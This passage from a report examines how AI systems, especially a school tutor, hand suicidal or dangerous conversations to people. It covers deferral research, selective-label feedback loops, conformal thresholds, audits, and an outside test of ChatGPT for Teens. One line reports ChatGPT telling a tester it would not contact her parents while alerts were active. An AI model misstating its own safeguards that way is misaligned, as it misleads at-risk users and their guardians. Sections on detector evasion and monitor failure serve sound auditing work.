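Joint training makes the reviewers' absence more dangerous, because the detector may be weakest on the cases it was trained to pass to them. An operator whose reviewers go home at night should test the detector without them.

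Some recent work accounts for the time posts wait for review. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) criticise platforms that use a fixed threshold to send posts to reviewers. Their system weighs the harm a review could prevent against the delay it would cause for other posts. It also accounts for how much harm varies among posts of the same type. "I'll kill you" is nearly always harmless in a gaming chat, but the exceptions are so serious that reviewing it may be more valuable than reviewing a type of post that is always mildly rude.

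In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to language models that answer questions. As the queue for the experts grows, the system lowers the accuracy it requires to let an answer stand. When the queue is full, the system cannot defer. That may be tolerable for the maths and medical exam questions in their tests, but a suicidal student needs a route that bypasses the queue. They also assume that the experts are always right.

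Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several AI agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, continuing to work, and withdrawing the question if it finds the answer itself. On simulated tasks, the average cost of their policy was 18 to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The tutor should likewise send its notice early, but it should not withdraw the notice if the student denies being in danger.

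Waiting too long can also leave the person less able to help. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When staff took over because the AI had reached its technical limits, service quality matched that of chats handled entirely by people, although the chats took 19% longer. Staff were much less effective once a customer's mood had deteriorated. Annoyed shoppers are a poor model for patients in crisis, but a policy trained only on whether staff took over would not learn the value of taking over sooner.

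### Language models that learn when to ask

Developers can also train a language model itself to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that using reinforcement learning to reward a model for each well-chosen question to a person improved both its questions and its success at the tasks. The improvement carried over between database queries and software engineering. The reward had to include a safeguard against models that never ask.

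DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model on worked examples that weighted the chance of an error by how bad it would be. The model then chose correctly between acting and escalating in essentially every test, including on a type of task it had not been trained on. But the prompt included the likely accuracy of the model's prediction. Without that figure, the model made up its own and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. Training had not taught it to estimate the probability of an error, which is the hard part of deciding when to hand over.

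*TACIT-Switch* (2026) sets its threshold on risk that accumulates over a task instead of on a single step. It hands off to another model rather than a person, but the idea suits conversations with a patient who sleeps a little less each week.

With about 100 warranted cases a week and few reliable records of counsellors' mistakes, a school district has too little data to learn the whole policy. It should train the system to estimate risk, measure how quickly each recipient responds, and leave the choice of action to written rules that a parent can read.

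### Why the files mislead

The district knows what happened mainly in the conversations it escalated. If the tutor doesn't escalate a conversation, no counsellor follows it up, and the file looks the same whether the student was joking or in despair. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such files estimates how likely danger is given that somebody was already worried, rather than how likely it is across all conversations. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child-abuse hotline, where the outcome becomes known only if staff investigate the call.

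A successful handover can also look like a false alarm. Suppose the district trained its detector on whether students later harmed themselves. The detector alerts counsellors to 100 students, 20 of whom would harm themselves without help, and the counsellors prevent 15 of those cases. The files now contain five cases of self-harm among 100 alerts, so a detector retrained on them would score similar students at 5% instead of 20%. If the cutoff for an alert were 10%, counsellors would no longer be alerted to these students, and without help 20 in every 100 would harm themselves.

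Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe the same effect in hospitals, along with its opposite. In their example, a model gives a group of patients a 9% chance of survival, so doctors do not offer them a life-support treatment. The patients die, and the retrained model puts the next group's chance at zero. The tutor could do something similar with indirectly worded messages. If it never passes them to a person, nobody confirms one as a real case, and each round of retraining pushes their scores lower.

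For this reason, a model's accuracy after launch is a poor measure of its benefit. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a model can stay accurate while its use does harm, and if it gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk cases, it may be helping.

The solution is to train the detector on clinicians' judgements of whether each conversation warranted a handoff, not on what happened afterwards. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats labels assigned this way as independent of the decision that followed. But clinicians disagree, and someone has to settle the differences. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), which describes safeguards for mental-health chatbots, two clinicians labelled 94 test items, and 52 of the final labels were those of the more experienced clinician. A detector trained on labels like these would reproduce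 one person's judgement, including any blind spots.

### Users who learn the rule

Users also change what they write once they know what sets off an alert. In 2012 Instagram banned some hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied 2.4 million posts and found 672 altered spellings of 17 hashtags. Over time the spellings moved further from the originals, and newcomers drove much of the change. Altered spellings did not grow as rapidly on Twitter over the same period, so the ban is the most likely cause.

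Those users wanted others to find their posts, so they had to agree on a code. A student alone with a tutor has less need for a code and may say nothing. The people most at risk may also have the strongest motive to avoid detection. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. The more serious their condition, the less they wanted the AI to escalate a crisis. Their most common reason for turning to AI was to avoid burdening other people, which a handover would do.

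Adaptation also skews the next round of training. Citron (2024), a law professor, argues that disabled and LGBTQ+ students are especially likely to censor themselves under school surveillance. If so, a detector retrained on what students still write will have the fewest examples from these groups. An operator can tell users which dangers lead to a handover without publishing the words that raise a score, but it cannot stop users from telling each other what triggered a handover.

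### Repairing the record

The most direct repair is to have people read some conversations that the system did not flag. A purely random sample is very inefficient, because the district's lenient setting misses five warranted cases among 97,907 unflagged conversations, and a reader would have to read nearly 20,000 to find one. Under the strict setting, the 1,813 conversations that only the lenient setting would have flagged contain 15 warranted cases, and reading 500 of them would find about four. The district should read mostly from that group and keep a smaller random sample of the lowest-scoring conversations, where students using a private code would appear. A reader who finds a student in danger has to act on it. Lykouris and Weng include such reading in their system by reserving a place in the review queue for one post at a time, chosen mainly for what the system can learn from its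 label.

Differences between reviewers can help too. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the fact that a case one reviewer would have dismissed may go by chance to another who investigates it. If flags go to whichever reviewer is free, the cases that only the more cautious reviewers forward show what the less cautious ones dismiss. This fails if the night reviewer sees different students from the day reviewer. Reviewers may also know things that are not in the file, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then give only a range for a system's performance.

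Later events reveal some missed cases. *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* looked at Danish child-protection referrics in which the authorities had not intervened during the four-month investigation. They intervened soon afterwards in 15.2% of these referrals, which the researchers count as misses. More than 60% of the misses were in the top fifth of the model's risk scores. A school could similarly look up the tutor's score whenever it learns another way that a student is in danger, but it would never learn about the students who got through a crisis alone.

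The district can estimate the effect of alerts by comparing students just above and just below the threshold. Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell used this method in 1960 to study the effect of a merit award, comparing students who narrowly won it with students who narrowly missed it. Students whose conversations score 1.9% and 2.1% should be much alike, except that only the second group's counsellors get an alert. If the second group later uses counselling more, the alerts are probably the reason. But the comparison covers only students near the threshold, few of whom are in danger, so it doesn't show the effect of an alert for a student whose conversation scores 40%.

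Feedback from recipients is easy to collect, but it covers only the alerts they received. It can also reflect their fatigue. If a tired counsellor marks every alert after four o'clock as a non-issue, a detector retrained on her responses will learn to classify late-afternoon messages as harmless. Clinicians should relabel a sample of her alerts before anyone trains on them.

### Experimenting near the threshold

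Withholding some alerts at random would be the quickest way to learn what alerts achieve. There is a serious argument for doing this near the 2% threshold. At exactly 2%, the expected harm of sending an alert equals the expected harm of not sending it, so choosing at random would leave a student no worse off on average.

The argument assumes that the score and the cost ratio are both right, but the district would be running the experiment because it does not know whether they are. A reviewer who has read the conversation and believes the student is in danger also can't leave the decision to chance. A student who has to use the tutor for homework never agreed to take part. The district should not withhold alerts at random, even if it learns more slowly as a result.

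Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomised trials of hospital prediction models, with only some units using the model, but acknowledge that trials can be slow, expensive or unethical. A trial is easiest to defend when the operator cannot serve everyone at once. If the district can afford night reviewers for only half its schools this year, drawing lots is a fair way to decide which schools get them, and no school loses a service it already had.

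Within a school, the district can randomise among actions that intrude very little. The tutor might use one of two wordings to ask about suicide, or offer a counsellor either by chat or by appointment. Every student still gets the question, the helpline number and any handover that a reviewer orders. If 30% of students accept the offer in one form and 40% in the other, about 360 students in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Accepting an offer doesn't show that a student is safer, so the counsellors should also check whether the students turned up.

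Anyone who mentions a plan, a method or something already done should leave the experiment at once and get the normal response. People with no stake in the product should approve the design, and one of them should have the power to stop the experiment.

Saketos and colleagues' algorithm explores in the safer direction. While it has little evidence about a type of answer, it uses a worst-case estimate and sends more of those answers to a person. For the tutor, that person should be the reviewer, because gathering data should not involve unnecessary police visits. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes how to change the whole policy gradually. It uses data from a policy already considered safe to limit how far a new one may depart from it, so that expected harm stays below a chosen level. With harms as rare as suicide, though, the old policy's data may contain too few cases to set a useful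 limit.

### A guarantee on misses, worked in full

If the school board wants the detector to miss no more than 5% of warranted cases, conformal risk control (Angelopoulos, Bates et al., 2022) can set a threshold that meets this target without assumptions about how the detector works.

1. Clinicians label 200 warranted cases, drawn at random from all warranted cases. The developer must not have trained the detector on them.
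2. The detector scores each one.
3. For any threshold, R is the share of the 200 that score below it, which the detector would miss.
4. With n as the number of cases, the district picks the highest threshold that satisfies:

(n ÷ (n + 1)) × R + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ 0.05

If the detector misses k of the 200, R is k ÷ 200 and the left side becomes (k + 1) ÷ 201. Nine misses give 10 ÷ 201, or 4.98%, which meets the target, but ten give 11 ÷ 201, or 5.47%, which exceeds it. The district can therefore allow at most nine misses, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest of the 200 scores.

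The formula adds one because the next case might also be a miss. If the next warranted case resembles the other 200, it is equally likely to take any place when all 201 cases are ranked by score. The detector misses it only if it takes one of the lowest ten places, which has a chance of 10 ÷ 201.

This guarantee holds on average over many possible samples of 200, as Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*. With any one sample, there is about a 45% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%, and a 5% chance that it is above roughly 7.7%. A board that wants to be 95% sure of staying within 5% can allow only four misses. Hultberg and colleagues give a version of the guarantee that holds with high probability at every point as the sample grows.

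An average can also hide a high miss rate in one group. If 40 of the 200 students wrote in Spanish and eight of the nine misses were theirs, the detector missed 20% of them and under 1% of the others. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to meet several targets at once by finding a threshold for each and using the most cautious one. For the 40 students who wrote in Spanish, the formula allows one miss. With fewer than 19 cases, the formula can't support a 5% target.

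The formula does not limit false alarms. If the tenth-lowest score is very low, the tutor may have to flag half of all conversations, in which case the district needs a better detector. The guarantee also does not cover later stages, so if a reviewer dismisses one in ten of the warranted cases the tutor flags, the total missed rises to about 14.5%.

Finding the 200 cases is the hardest part. At one warranted case per 1,000 conversations, clinicians would have to read about 200,000 conversations chosen at random. Past alerts include only cases that the old detector caught, so a guarantee based on them would not cover the kinds it misses. The district can instead read more of the high-scoring conversations and give each low-scoring case extra weight to compensate. A few heavily weighted cases can then dominate the result, so the district will need more than 200 cases.

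### When new cases stop resembling old ones

The guarantee depends on the next case being like the 200 past cases. New slang, a younger intake or an update to the tutor can break that assumption. Suppose a fifth of next year's cases that warrant a handoff use a code that the detector always misses, while the rest resemble the old ones. The miss rate would be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 5%, or 24%, while the certified rate would remain 5%.

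The rule itself can cause the change. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study guarantees of this kind when people react to a system and its owner keeps retraining it until both stop changing. L measures how strongly the data shift when the system changes. At L = 0.5, the owner needs about four times as much data as it would if nobody reacted, and at L = 0.9 about 100 times as much. When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee an informative result in every such setting. Nobody has measured L for students and a tutor, but if 200 cases were enough without any reaction, L = 0.9 would require about 20,000, or nearly four years of the district's warranted cases.

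The district should label a fresh sample every school year and before any change of detector. Between samples, it can look at students in danger who were brought to a counsellor by a friend, parent or teacher. If a student had also written to the tutor about the danger, the district can check what score the detector gave. If the true miss rate were 5%, three or more of the first ten such students would have low scores only about 1% of the time. These students aren't a random sample, so this check can't replace the yearly labelling, but three or more low scores would be a good reason to do the labelling early.

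## Auditing the policy

A district that chose its threshold carefully and published its reasons can still end up running a different policy from the one it wrote. The vendor may update the detector, an overloaded reviewer may start skimming, or a counsellor may set up an email rule that files every alert unread. An auditor has to check whether the system catches the cases that warrant a handoff, whether alerts arrive and somebody acts on them, whether errors fall mainly on particular groups, and whether the written policy is the one in force. An auditor can compare the threshold in the software's settings with the published one in an afternoon, but counting missed cases takes far longer because nobody has a list of them.

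### Estimating misses from a sample

Under the school's lenient setting, about five warranted cases lie among 97,907 unflagged conversations. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 of these at random and finds no warranted case. If a share r of the unflagged conversations are warranted cases, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)^1000, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three:

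highest plausible rate after n readings with no finds ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an audit of 1,000 unflagged conversations finds no missed cases, the upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. Across all 97,907 unflagged conversations, that would be about 290 missed cases. As the detector caught 95, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 25% to 100%. A vendor that advertises such an audit has therefore told its customers very little about the detector's sensitivity. To rule out a sensitivity below 90% in this way, the auditor would have to read about 24,000 conversations without finding a missed case.

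The auditor can work more efficiently by reading mostly conversations from just below the threshold, as when collecting training cases. In this example, the auditor still reads 1,000 conversations.

| Detector's score | Unflagged conversations | Conversations read | Each miss found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 500 | 4 |
| Lower | 10,000 | 250 | 40 |
| Lowest | 85,907 | 250 | about 344 |

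If four of the five misses are in the top row and one is in the middle, the chance of finding at least one rises from 5% to about 69%. To estimate the total, the auditor multiplies each find by the number in the last column. A single find in the bottom row would add 344 to the estimate, and even if the auditor finds none there, that row could still contain about 1,000 misses. Weighted sampling is good at finding cases that the detector nearly caught but poor at ruling out misses with very low scores, such as messages in a private code, so the auditor should report each row separately.

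A second detector gives another estimate. Suppose it runs over the same week's conversations, clinicians read everything it flags, and they confirm 80 warranted cases, of which the first detector had caught 76. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently:

total cases ≈ first detector's cases × second detector's cases ÷ cases both found = 95 × 80 ÷ 76 = 100

Ecologists use much the same method to count fish in a lake. It assumes that the two detectors miss cases independently, but detectors trained on the same examples will probably miss many of the same cases. If another 20 students wrote in a code that neither detector could recognize, the estimate would still be 100, while the first detector's true sensitivity would be 79%. The second detector should therefore come from a different developer and work in a different way.

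The people reading the sample will also overlook cases, particularly if they expect to find none. The auditor can mix in 50 conversations that clinicians have already judged to warrant a handoff, without telling the readers which they are. If the readers recognise only 40, the auditor should divide the estimated number of missed handoffs by 0.8.

Auditors can also use known incidents as a check that does not depend on a detector. When the school learns some other way that a student has been in danger, the auditor can look up how her messages scored, whether a reviewer opened them, and whether anyone answered the alert. In the *Gavalas* case, this would show whether any person at Google read the conversations behind the 38 flags. Tracing incidents back cannot give a reliable miss rate, but it is the best way to find out which stage failed. Because hindsight makes warnings look obvious, whoever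 reads the messages should judge them alongside similar ones from students who came to no harm.

### Testing ChatGPT for Teens from outside

Anyone can test an alert system without the operator's help by posing as a user. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, did this with ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and safeguards that OpenAI launched in August 2026. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published that October, describes how testers created more than a dozen free teen accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. They followed scripts for four invented teenagers: one was suicidal, one was cutting herself and two had eating disorders. In each script, the teenager disclosed the danger explicitly within the first few exchanges.

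The Institute also ran a much larger set of mental-health prompts on other linked accounts, before and after the launch. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts warranted a crisis resource such as a hotline.

| Accounts | What the testers sent | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | Scripted conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour | None |
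| A 13-year-old's account, before the launch | 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| Another 13-year-old's account, after the launch | 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource | Two, each within an hour of testing on that topic |

The Institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, a student who has used ChatGPT only for homework before disclosing a crisis may be no better protected than someone with a new account.

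OpenAI replied that it checks identities before linking a parent to a teenager, which can take several hours, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour of linking the accounts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes a company representative asking what would happen if it connected a teenager to "a bad actor". That is a good reason for the checks, but parents should be able to see when alerts become active. The Institute answered that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Fowler (2026), writing from inside the Institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, says that some failures came well after the linking period.

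How much the failures prove depends on how many accounts were ready to send alerts. If 12 were, getting no alerts from their 12 conversations would mean the system alerts on at most about 22% of conversations like these. If only four were, it could alert on as many as 53%. A parent would expect a far higher rate than even 53% after a child has asked for a plan to end her life.

The inference about account history is weaker. All four alerts came from paid accounts, while the new accounts were free. The accounts that produced alerts had also received hundreds of prompts, which gave the detector many more chances to respond. After the launch, the Institute got two alerts from 251 serious prompts, or about one in 125. If the detector ignored history and had a one in 125 chance of responding to each serious prompt, 12 new accounts that sent ten such prompts each would still have a 38% chance of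 producing no alerts. One alert email also dates from 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, so that account had weeks of history only if testers had used it earlier.

A better test would give every account the same subscription and link each one a week in advance. It would then randomly assign some accounts a history of homework and others a history of distress, and send the same script from all of them. The results should include when each account was linked. They should also include the date of each conversation, because OpenAI's alerts about eating disorders went live only on 10 September and no earlier conversation could have triggered one.

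The suicidal character lives with an abusive father, and her mother is dead. One tester wrote that the father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The test counts the absence of a parental alert as a failure, but alerting him might have been the most dangerous result. Each script should therefore specify the correct recipient of an alert as well as the correct level of urgency.

An outside test can show that a system fails under stated conditions, but not how often real teenagers go unnoticed, since their messages differ from the test scripts. When no alert arrives, the tester also cannot tell whether the detector missed the conversation, a reviewer dismissed the flag or the email was not delivered. OpenAI could identify the cause by giving an independent auditor its internal records of the test conversations.

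The method used in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* still has much to recommend it. The Institute set the right answers in advance and looked for unnecessary responses as well as missing ones. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that did not need one. The Institute also reran the same prompts after the update. Before the update, nearly every reply to a serious prompt included a question, often a check on whether the user was safe. Afterwards, only 13% did. The Institute acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not be the cause. Either way, operators have a reason to repeat their tests after every update. The report discloses that the Institute gets part of its funding from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates.

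A district can run the same kind of test on its tutor, including at night and during holidays. It should list the auditor's phone numbers as the parents' contact details on the test accounts and ensure that nobody can call the police about those accounts by mistake. If 60 scripted conversations in a row reach a counsellor, the failure rate for conversations of that kind is probably below 5%. The auditor should also record what the AI tells the user. On one linked account with alerts on, ChatGPT told the tester that it would not contact her parents.

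### Errors that fall on particular groups

False alarms are easy to compare between groups because there are so many of them. Suppose 99,900 of the tutor's conversations don't warrant a handoff, and 5,000 of those are with students who are learning English. The detector wrongly flags 200 of the 5,000, or 4%, and 1,798 of the other 94,900, or 1.9%. A conversation that doesn't warrant a handoff is therefore about twice as likely to be flagged if the student is learning English.

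Misses are much harder to compare. If the district knows of 40 warranted cases among these students and the detector missed two, the miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 17%. Several districts using the same detector can pool their cases to narrow that range. The auditor can also send pairs of scripted messages that differ only in language, dialect or the student's name, and count how often the detector treats the two differently. Pairs are the best way to test for differences by sexuality, which a school should not record. A message about a breakup should get the same score whether the student mentions a girlfriend or a boyfriend.

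The share of flags that are correct rises with the base rate, so it is a misleading basis for comparing groups. If the rate of warranted cases is two in 1,000 among older students and one in 1,000 among younger students, 8.7% of the example detector's flags will be correct for older students and 4.5% for younger students, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both.

Even when a detector is unbiased, the people who receive its alerts can treat users unequally. The auditor should compare how they handle alerts of the same grade for different groups of users, including how often they call the police or start disciplinary proceedings, and how long they take to respond.

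### What AI companies disclose

OpenAI's figure of more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026 is one of the few numbers any AI company has published about its handovers. OpenAI has over a billion weekly users, so this is about one referral for every five million people, but that rate does not show whether the company refers too many conversations or too few. If reviewers read 250 conversations and referred 200, they may have seen only the most obvious cases. If they read 50,000, they rejected nearly all of them, and somebody should check a sample of those rejected. Rijo points out that OpenAI also did not name the countries involved, give a figure for an earlier quarter or separate threats to particular people from broader plots. A higher number next quarter could mean more threats, more users or a lower threshold.

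OpenAI already publishes comparable figures for disclosures that governments request. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but gives no figure for referrals that OpenAI makes without a request from a judge or police officer. These referrals are apparently far more common than emergency requests.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and an update every six months after that. Rijo notes that it has not committed to specific metrics, only to "relevant data" and "meaningful findings". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals,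 Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no number for chats ended or accounts paused or banned. The report should include these numbers as well as referrals, because a company can ban a dangerous user without telling anyone, as happened in Tumbler Ridge.

Other companies' written policies are similarly short on detail. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, had three evaluators read 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. None of the companies disclosed which facts decide whether it refers a conversation to the police, what the exceptions are, or whether it tells the user afterwards. Nor did any explain which document prevails when its privacy policy permits more sharing than its safety notice describes. Users therefore cannot tell what will happen to their conversations, and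 auditors have no stated rule to test the company against. A company worried that publishing a precise rule would help dangerous users avoid detection could show the more detailed indicators only to an auditor.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a narrower study, *AI Accomplices?*, on 23 November 2026. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno examined what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say about users who seek help with violence. They also asked two versions of each company's chatbot the same five questions twice, including who sends a conversation to a human reviewer and who decides to involve the police. They concluded that all three companies put the burden on users and say very little about who inside the company deals with violations. They could not find out who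 was accountable at Baidu.

A chatbot's answers are good evidence of what users are likely to hear about the review process, but the model may have no information about that process, so they are poor evidence of what the company does. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 said that threats of violence go automatically to human moderators for real-time review, but under the English-language terms for the ERNIE Bot preview, the operator is "not required" to screen content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said police involvement would typically require a legal order, though companies sometimes report serious content voluntarily. Anthropic later made such reports about threats of violence. An auditor should ask the AI the same questions and compare its answers with the written policy and the staff rota.

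Outside pressure may improve disclosure. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* complains that OpenAI wrote its own threshold with minimal outside oversight or audit. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises a proposal from New York University's Center on Tech Policy to require chatbot providers to maintain, disclose and follow a policy for escalating violent plans. The requirement to follow the policy is the most useful part because it gives an auditor something to test. According to *Responses to transparency notices*, published by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, the regulator can already compel AI services to answer questions about their compliance, with civil penalties for refusing, and can publish summaries of their answers.

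### A minimum set of public figures

Before the test, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* asked for several useful numbers, including how many parents had linked accounts, how long alerts took to reach them and how often the system failed to send one. The table shows the minimum any operator should report. The first three counts, the false alarms and the central estimate of misses come from the school's full detection chain, and the other entries are invented.

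| Figure | The district's tutor, one week |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 |
| Flagged conversations that a reviewer read | 293 |
| Handovers, by first recipient | 98, all to counsellors |
| What recipients did next | 31 calls to parents, 2 to an ambulance, none to the police |
| Handovers that clinicians later judged to be false alarms | 10 |
| Estimated misses, with the plausible range and the method | 12 (4 to 70), from weighted sampling |
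| Time from the user's message to a recipient taking the case | Half within 9 minutes, 95% within 50 |
| Handovers that nobody took within the time limit | 3 |
| Miss and false-alarm rates by group | In a separate table, with ranges |
| Complaints, and how many the operator upheld | 5, of which 2 |
| Changes to the detector, the threshold or staffing | New detector version on Tuesday |

Operators will most want to leave out the range of estimated misses, because it looks bad. Without it, an operator can improve every number in the table by raising its threshold. Reviewers would read less, false alarms would fall and counsellors would respond faster, but more students in danger would go unnoticed.

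The district should publish these figures once a term instead of weekly. A small school should combine its figures with those of other schools, because "one call to an ambulance" in a school of 400 students identifies a child to everyone who saw the ambulance.

### Records of each decision

For every conversation that a reviewer opens, the operator should record:

1. when the user sent the messages that raised the score
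2. the score, the version of the detector and the threshold at the time
3. what the reviewer read and decided, with a one-sentence reason
4. whom the reviewer tried to contact, when, and who took the case
5. what the AI or the reviewer told the user, and the reason for any delay in telling them
6. what the recipient did, and whether a clinician later judged the handover warranted
7. any complaint or correction.

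Decisions not to hand over a conversation need the same record as decisions to hand one over. The most important question about Tumbler Ridge concerns a conversation that reviewers read but the company did not refer. The clinician's judgement in item 6 matters because later events do not reliably show whether a handover was warranted.

Staff should write the record as events happen, and the software should save later changes as additions without overwriting the original. In the San Francisco case, a record with the time of each step would show whether the detector, the review or the decision caused the delay before Anthropic called the police.

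Keeping records for audits can conflict with privacy. If the operator deletes the text of dismissed flags after 30 days, an auditor who checks once a year will have almost none left to read. The auditor should instead draw a sample every month, have clinicians label it before the text is deleted, and keep only the labels and scores.

### Who reads the conversations, and who audits a small school

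To estimate how many cases the policy misses, strangers have to read conversations in which nobody was in danger. Weighted sampling spreads this intrusion less evenly, because it concentrates on students whose messages scored just below the threshold. In the earlier example, the auditor reads a quarter of these students' conversations but only one in 344 of the conversations with the lowest scores. Many of the students just below the threshold will be sad, and some will have written about their families or their sexuality.

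The intrusion is worth accepting if it is small and users know about it. The tutor's notice should say that auditors read a sample of chats. Auditors should read these chats on the operator's system, with names removed and no way to copy the text. The operator should keep a separate key that links each conversation to a student, so that a reviewer can find the student if an auditor finds a case that somebody missed. The auditor should not have that key.

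US privacy law allows schools and clinics to share records with an outside auditor under certain conditions. FERPA lets a school give records to a contractor doing a job that its staff would otherwise do, provided that the school directly controls how the contractor uses them. HIPAA treats quality review as part of a clinic's normal operations, so the clinic can hire an outside reviewer under a contract that imposes the same privacy rules. The school or clinic should not use its control over the records to control the findings, so the contract should give the auditor the right to publish results that don't identify anyone.

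A small school has too few warranted cases to estimate how often its detector misses one. If 400 students each have three conversations a week with the tutor, about 43 warranted cases will arise in a 36-week school year. At a 5% miss rate, the detector would miss about two of them. Fifty such schools together would have more than 2,000 warranted cases, enough to compare several groups of students. A regional education agency, or a group of districts that use the same product, should commission one audit of the detector for all of them. Small clinics can do the same through a health network or a professional association. The vendor can contribute to the cost, but it should not choose the auditor or select the conversations.

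A joint audit cannot check whether anyone at a particular school responds, so each school has to check this itself, which requires no statistics. Once a term, a staff member should send a scripted message from a test account on a Friday evening, record who responds and when, and check that the contact list is up to date. If nobody responds before Monday, the school must change either its staffing or what it tells students about the tutor.
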